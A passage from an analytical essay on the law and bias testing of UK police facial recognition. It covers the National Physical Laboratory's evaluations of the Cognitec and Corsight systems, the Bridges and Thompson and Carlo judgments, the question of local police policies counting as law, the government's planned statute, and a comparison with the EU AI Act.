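The worst results so far come from retrospective searches, in which police compare a still image of an unknown person with stored photographs. For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested the software that forces across the country use to search the Police National Database. It searched for people who were not among the stored photographs and counted how often the software still returned a match. At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, rising to 9.9% for Black women.

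Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false matches, and with them the difference between groups in false-match rates. But the groups still differed in how often the software found a person who was among the stored photographs. It found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. A false match in this kind of search casts suspicion on someone whose photograph is on file, rather than on a passer-by as in live scanning.

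According to the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the government had commissioned the test in winter 2023, when the software was already in use. After the evaluation came out in December 2025, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design", DIGIT reported. The Information Commissioner's Office was disappointed that nobody had told it about the problem earlier.

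### Essex and the tests of 2026

Essex Police began regular live scanning in August 2024 with software from another company, Corsight. The force's equality assessment (Essex Police, 2026) lists test results that the supplier provided during procurement, including a study by the US Department of Homeland Security. The force later commissioned tests from Cambridge University and the National Physical Laboratory. Computer Weekly reported that the Cambridge researchers found the system significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than others, which means that a wanted person who walks past the cameras is more likely to be caught if they are Black. Essex suspended its deployments, and the Information Commissioner's Office made the decision public, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

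The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reused the 2022 footage. At a threshold of 55, on Corsight's own scale, the software recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only three participants set off false alerts, two of them Black and one Asian. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory expected a false alert for about 1 in 375 Black women. The rate suggested in national police guidance is less than 1 in 1,000, and the laboratory judged the system not equitable at that setting.

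Essex Police settled on a threshold of 55. Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, had advised the force not to go below 50 without exceptional operational need, and not to go above 55 because a higher threshold might miss offenders who threaten the public. The force's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. This is true of the laboratory's results at 55 but not at 50 or below.

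Essex also says that it does not routinely collect data on the ethnicity, age or sex of the people on its watchlists. The Information Commissioner's Office wants all forces to test for bias from the watchlist as well as from the software, according to Sky News' *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* (2026). Essex can hardly test its watchlists for bias without that data, and no trade secret prevents the force from collecting it.

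Big Brother Watch accused Essex Police of taking the company's claims at face value and deploying a system the force had not tested. That is a little harsh, since the evidence included a study by a US government department. But by the group's count, the police had scanned 2.5 million people before the problem was discovered, and the Bridges judges had asked forces to satisfy themselves about bias.

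### What secrecy still hides

The laboratory can measure how often one version of a program makes errors at a given setting, but it cannot explain why Black women get more false alerts than white men. Researchers would probably need the training data to do that. Updates are a more immediate problem. Roberts told the court that NEC releases a new version about once a year, and Corsight has told Essex it has already improved its software in response to the findings. Test results for an old version may be a poor guide to the new one. A contract that required the supplier to submit every update for independent testing, and allowed the testers to publish, would address this problem better than open source code.

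The tests need to be broader. All three used the same group of about 400 people, and the live footage came from five bright summer days. The laboratory left people of mixed ethnicity out of its comparisons between ethnic groups.

In November 2026 the government announced plans to require rigorous independent testing of police technologies for bias by age, gender and race. Such a law would supply much of the detail that Zalnieriute found missing from the judgment. But the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) does not commit to opening up code, training data or contracts. It also describes a new program for retrospective searches as "without bias", which tests of this kind cannot prove.

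## Local police policies as law

Zalnieriute's third complaint is that the judges let a police force's own published policy count as "law". They found South Wales Police's rules too loose but did not require Parliament to supply better ones.

### What "in accordance with the law" demands

The High Court held in 2019 that British police could use facial recognition without an Act of Parliament, because their common law duty to prevent and detect crime gave them the power to do so. They would have needed a statute for physically intrusive methods, such as taking fingerprints or a DNA swab. Nobody challenged this point on appeal.

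Having the power is not enough under Article 8. The Court of Appeal adopted a standard summary of the further conditions:

- The measure must have some basis in domestic law.
- The rules must be accessible, which means that the authorities have published them and people can understand them.
- The rules must be foreseeable, so that people can tell in what circumstances the authorities may use the power.
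- The rules must not leave so much discretion that the scope of the power depends in practice on "the will of those who apply it".

Codes and policies can meet these conditions as well as statutes can, provided they operate within a framework of law and someone can enforce them. They need not settle every case in advance, but the more intrusive the measure is, the more precise they must be. The judges ranked the intrusiveness of live facial recognition between that of the DNA retention in S and Marper and that of the database entries in Catt, which concerned police notes on a peaceful protester. They thought it more intrusive than ordinary CCTV because it was new, processed sensitive data automatically, and captured many people of no interest to the police.

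### The "who" and "where" questions

At the hearing, Jason Beer QC, the barrister for South Wales Police, used the force's documents to argue that they contained the necessary limits. According to the force's privacy assessment, a watchlist could include people wanted on suspicion of an offence, people wanted on warrants, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges accepted the first three categories, which were objective, but the last could cover anyone of interest to the police. A later assessment omitted it, so the documents were inconsistent. The operating procedure covered the size of the watchlist and the quality of the images, but barely covered who could be on it.

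Beer had even less to offer on where the system could be used. He could cite only a statement that the force had used it at "all event types", from music and sport to indoor arenas, which set no limit on future use. As an example of a proper limit, the judges mentioned a rule requiring officers to have reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist will be at the location. They added that a good answer to the "who" question might also settle the "where" question, since the police would normally go where they expected to find the people they were looking for.

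### Why the judges accepted local rules

The Court of Appeal relied on Munjaz v United Kingdom (2012), in which the European Court of Human Rights found that a high-security hospital's own rules on seclusion were clear enough to protect patients against arbitrary treatment. Since Bridges had complained about one force's use of facial recognition in its own area, the Court of Appeal saw no reason why that force's policy, if published, could not provide the same protection.

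The analogy is imperfect because a patient is subject to one hospital's policy, whereas a commuter may pass through several police forces' areas in a day and would have to read a different document for each. But the rules in each area could still be clear, and Article 8 does not require them to be uniform.

### Zalnieriute's objection

Zalnieriute thinks that the judges should have pressed for national rules. Her argument has four steps:

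1. If a local policy counts as law, each force can write its own, and the forces will write different ones.
2. People will then find it harder to predict what the police may do.
3. Forces share information, so a careful force's safeguards are worth little once it has passed its data to a careless one.
4. A force that writes its own rules in effect decides the limits of its own power, which is what the requirement of law should prevent.

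The third step is the weakest for live scanning. Zalnieriute's evidence comes from the United States, where police in at least 40 states used facial recognition without a federal framework, and state and federal agencies opened their databases to one another. More than 600 agencies there reportedly used Clearview AI, a company that claimed to hold over three billion images. British forces are all subject to the same *Data Protection Act 2018*, and AFR Locate deleted the templates of ordinary passers-by, so police had nothing about them to share. The argument works better for retrospective searches, which use stored photographs.

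The fourth step is much stronger. A published policy restrains individual officers, and a court can hold the force to it, but the chief officer who approves the policy can replace it with a more permissive one. An Act of Parliament would at least give that decision to someone else.

Zalnieriute also calls the court's demands "minimal formalistic requirements", because the police can meet them by improving their documents while scanning as many people as before. This is a fair criticism of the legality test, which concerns how clearly the rules define a power, since a clear rule can still give the police wide powers. But excessive use is supposed to fail the separate test of proportionality, so the main problem for her is that the judges had set that test low as well.

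### The court's reply

The judges considered the risk of fragmentation briefly, although Zalnieriute writes that they did not consider it. They said that the choice between a national document and local policies was "not a matter for this Court", but that it might be prudent to make local policies consistent. They suggested that the Home Secretary could do this by amending the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice. Zalnieriute proposes the same amendment as one of three possible routes to national rules, along with changes to the Data Protection Act and a new law.

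The two sides disagree mainly about how much a court should demand. The judges had a good reason for restraint, since Article 8 requires law to meet a standard of quality, whoever writes it. However, the approach they suggested was weak, because breaking the Code does not in itself make a chief constable liable, and the commissioner who promoted it had no power to enforce it.

### National guidance since 2020

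The government took up the suggestion in a revised Code, in force since January 2022. Under the Code, chief officers should publish the categories of people they will put on watchlists and their criteria for when and where to use the cameras, but they still choose those categories and criteria themselves. In March 2022 the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, published more detailed national guidance, which a force may depart from if it has a good reason.

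This has not made the forces alike. South Wales Police typically uses watchlists of about 1,000 people, while the Metropolitan Police's lists averaged more than 15,000 between September 2024 and May 2025. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner reports "differences in practice between police forces" at deployments he had recently observed. Zalnieriute's prediction was right to that extent, but it is less clear that different written rules are the cause, because forces can also apply similar rules differently. In evidence given in 2025, Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, referred to the "replication" of policies from one force to another.

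### Thompson and Carlo

Carlo gave that evidence in the second major British case on live facial recognition, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026). She had stayed away from a demonstration at the King's coronation because the police planned to use the technology there. Her fellow claimant, Shaun Thompson, is a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of crime. On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge station, the software matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly injuring Thompson seriously. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints. He eventually satisfied them by showing a picture of his passport on his phone.

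The claimants sued in May 2024. The Metropolitan Police had decided in March to review its policy, and asked the court to pause the case until the review was finished. It accepted that some passages were unclear and might make the policy look more permissive than intended. The new version took effect on 11 September 2024. The claimants then dropped their challenge to the old policy, under a settlement that included a payment to Thompson, and challenged the new one. As a result, no court has ruled on the policy under which the police stopped Thompson.

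#### The new policy

The police may use the cameras only for the purposes in the table.

| Purpose | Where | Whom the police may look for |
|---|---|---|
| Crime hotspot | An area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rise in crime, is in the top quarter for the local command unit; also access routes within about 300 metres | People suspected of the main types of offence found there, suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, and people under certain court orders or public protection arrangements |
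| Missing person hotspot | An area where missing people are likely to be; also access routes within about 300 metres | All missing people the force is seeking |
| Protective security | In and around critical infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence points to a threat | Nine categories, including people with terrorism convictions |
| Specific intelligence | A place where a particular person is likely to be | Suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, missing or vulnerable people, and others |

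A senior officer must also decide that each deployment is proportionate. South Wales Police had no comparable rule in 2017, which suggests that Bridges changed how forces write their rules.

But the definition of a crime hotspot is broad. The force compares each small area with others in the same command unit, so every command unit has hotspots, however little crime there is. An area also qualifies if crime is rising quickly there, even from a low level. If the areas with the most crime and those with the fastest rise did not overlap, half of London would count as a hotspot.

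#### How much of London?

Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, tried to measure this for the claimants. He estimated that hotspots could cover 47% of the Metropolitan Police's territory, and that access routes could bring the total to 85%. Lindsey Chiswick, the force's director of performance, objected that he had included rivers, back gardens and other places where officers could not put a camera. She estimated that hotspots covered 25% of London, and that the parts where police could use the cameras covered 7.6%.

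Utley then looked only at roads, tracks and paths, and arrived at 52% for hotspots and 62% with access routes. These figures are not really comparable with Chiswick's 7.6%, which is a share of the whole surface of London, most of which is not public street. A pedestrian would learn more from Utley's method about how likely a given street is to be open to the cameras, though the two sides also disagreed about how much of London is a hotspot.

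The judges refused to admit his reports. They said that he had studied one part of the policy in isolation, and that there was "no inherent link" between the size of the area and the lawfulness of the rules. Even a policy that covers most of London may be lawful. He also had not studied how crowded the hotspots were, although the claimants argued that the police could choose almost any busy place.

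#### Why the policy survived

Lord Justice Holgate and Mrs Justice Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They held that a discretion becomes unlawful when it allows arbitrary decisions, made on a whim or for an improper purpose, and that breadth alone does not make it unlawful. They contrasted the policy with the power in Gillan v United Kingdom (2010), which let officers stop and search people on a hunch alone.

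Squires, now the claimants' barrister, argued that "operational experience", one of the grounds on which the police can identify a hotspot, was too vague. The judges took it to mean the force's collective knowledge of London, not one officer's instinct. They also thought the rules on purpose, people and places worked together, and considered it significant that Squires could not name a missing safeguard. Both sides agreed that the legality test is the same for Articles 10 and 11 as for Article 8, so the claims about expression and assembly failed for the same reasons.

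The judgment is weakest on the link between people and places. The Metropolitan Police conceded that people in several categories on a hotspot watchlist, such as those wanted by the courts, need not have any connection with the area. The judges replied that adding such names to a list causes "no more or less intrusion" on innocent people. But in the National Physical Laboratory's first test, which they had cited earlier, false alerts were about ten times as common with a watchlist of 10,000 as with one of 1,000. Longer lists therefore put more innocent people at risk, although the practical effect is now small because the force has raised its threshold and recorded only 12 false alerts between January and early October 2025.

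Long lists also weaken the limit on location. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case, calculated that the number of people the police identified at a deployment averaged 0.06% of the number on the watchlist, or about nine people for a list of 15,500. With a list that long, officers can expect to find somebody on it in almost any busy street. The judges accepted that the force may have used the same list in different places, but considered this a question about how the police applied the policy, which they had not been asked to decide.

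#### The argument nobody made

Squires told the court that the claimants were not raising proportionality. This kept the case simple, and he may have thought the point hard to win after Bridges, but it let the judges uphold the policy without asking whether the scanning was justified. They even counted the policy's own proportionality section as an "overarching constraint". Squires objected that this section merely required officers to obey the law. The judges answered that it gave officers practical guidance, for example on places of worship and on the risk of deterring protesters. The police still apply the policy themselves, which is very close to what Zalnieriute feared.

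One sentence in that section could help a future claimant because it requires officers to treat a deployment as less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects. The Metropolitan Police thus asks its officers to take everyone affected into account, as Bridges had unsuccessfully asked the Court of Appeal to do.

William Page, who teaches at Birmingham Law School, argues in a post for Inforrm that the judges only partly examined the technology's legality because the claim was narrow. He regrets that the claimants barely argued discrimination, since an instruction to "consider" the effect on particular groups will hardly stop police from choosing locations in a biased way. He also notes that the judges declined to discuss permanent cameras like those in Croydon, and he wants the police to amend the policy to cover them. According to Page, Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

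The case partly supports and partly weakens Zalnieriute's argument. The threat of litigation under the Bridges standard helped to produce a longer and stricter document, so the standard has some effect. But once the document existed, its breadth could not be challenged on this ground, and a claimant who objects to the amount of scanning will have to argue that it is disproportionate.

### The government's plan for a statute

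People who do not oppose the technology have also called for legislation. Gikay's *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) recommended an Act for the general rules and main safeguards, with secondary instruments for the detail. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office described the existing rules as a "vast patchwork system", which is roughly what Zalnieriute had concluded five years earlier, and promised to replace them.

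The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out a plan for a statute that would give the police and other public bodies specific powers and duties. A new independent watchdog would take over the work of the existing regulators, and the government would write a code of practice that would bind every force. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology.

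Besides the tests for bias, the plan would require the police to base their use of facial recognition on intelligence and keep it proportionate. They could scan only where officers believe that wanted people "could be present". This is looser than the example the Court of Appeal gave in 2020, which required reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist *will* be present. With a watchlist of 15,000 names, the plan's condition would rule out very little. The announcement contains no ban on permanent cameras or on scanning at protests, and no requirement that a judge approve deployments. It also mentions £11 million to triple the number of facial recognition vans.

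William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan, particularly the watchdog's powers to enforce compliance. But he asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. His first two questions matter most for Zalnieriute's argument, because ministers can usually change a code more easily than an Act.

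The Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, would also be limited to England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The Scottish government intends to ensure that police use of facial recognition is lawful before any deployments begin, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

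A statute would end the fragmentation Zalnieriute criticizes, but it might make police facial recognition harder to challenge. A British court can quash a police policy that breaches Article 8, but if an Act of Parliament does so, the court can only declare it incompatible with the Convention and leave Parliament to decide how to respond.

### The European Union's approach

By contrast, the EU's AI Act, which does not bind the United Kingdom, has since February 2025 prohibited the police from identifying people remotely and in real time in public places. The three exceptions are searching for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and finding suspects in a fixed list of serious crimes. Even then, a member state must first pass a law that allows it, and a judge or an independent authority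 must normally approve each use beforehand.

The EU's limits cover whom the police may look for and who decides, two matters that British law still leaves largely to the police. Ordinary theft is not on the EU's list of crimes, but in London the police can put suspected thieves on a watchlist for any hotspot where theft is one of the main offences. The officer who approves the deployment works for the same force.
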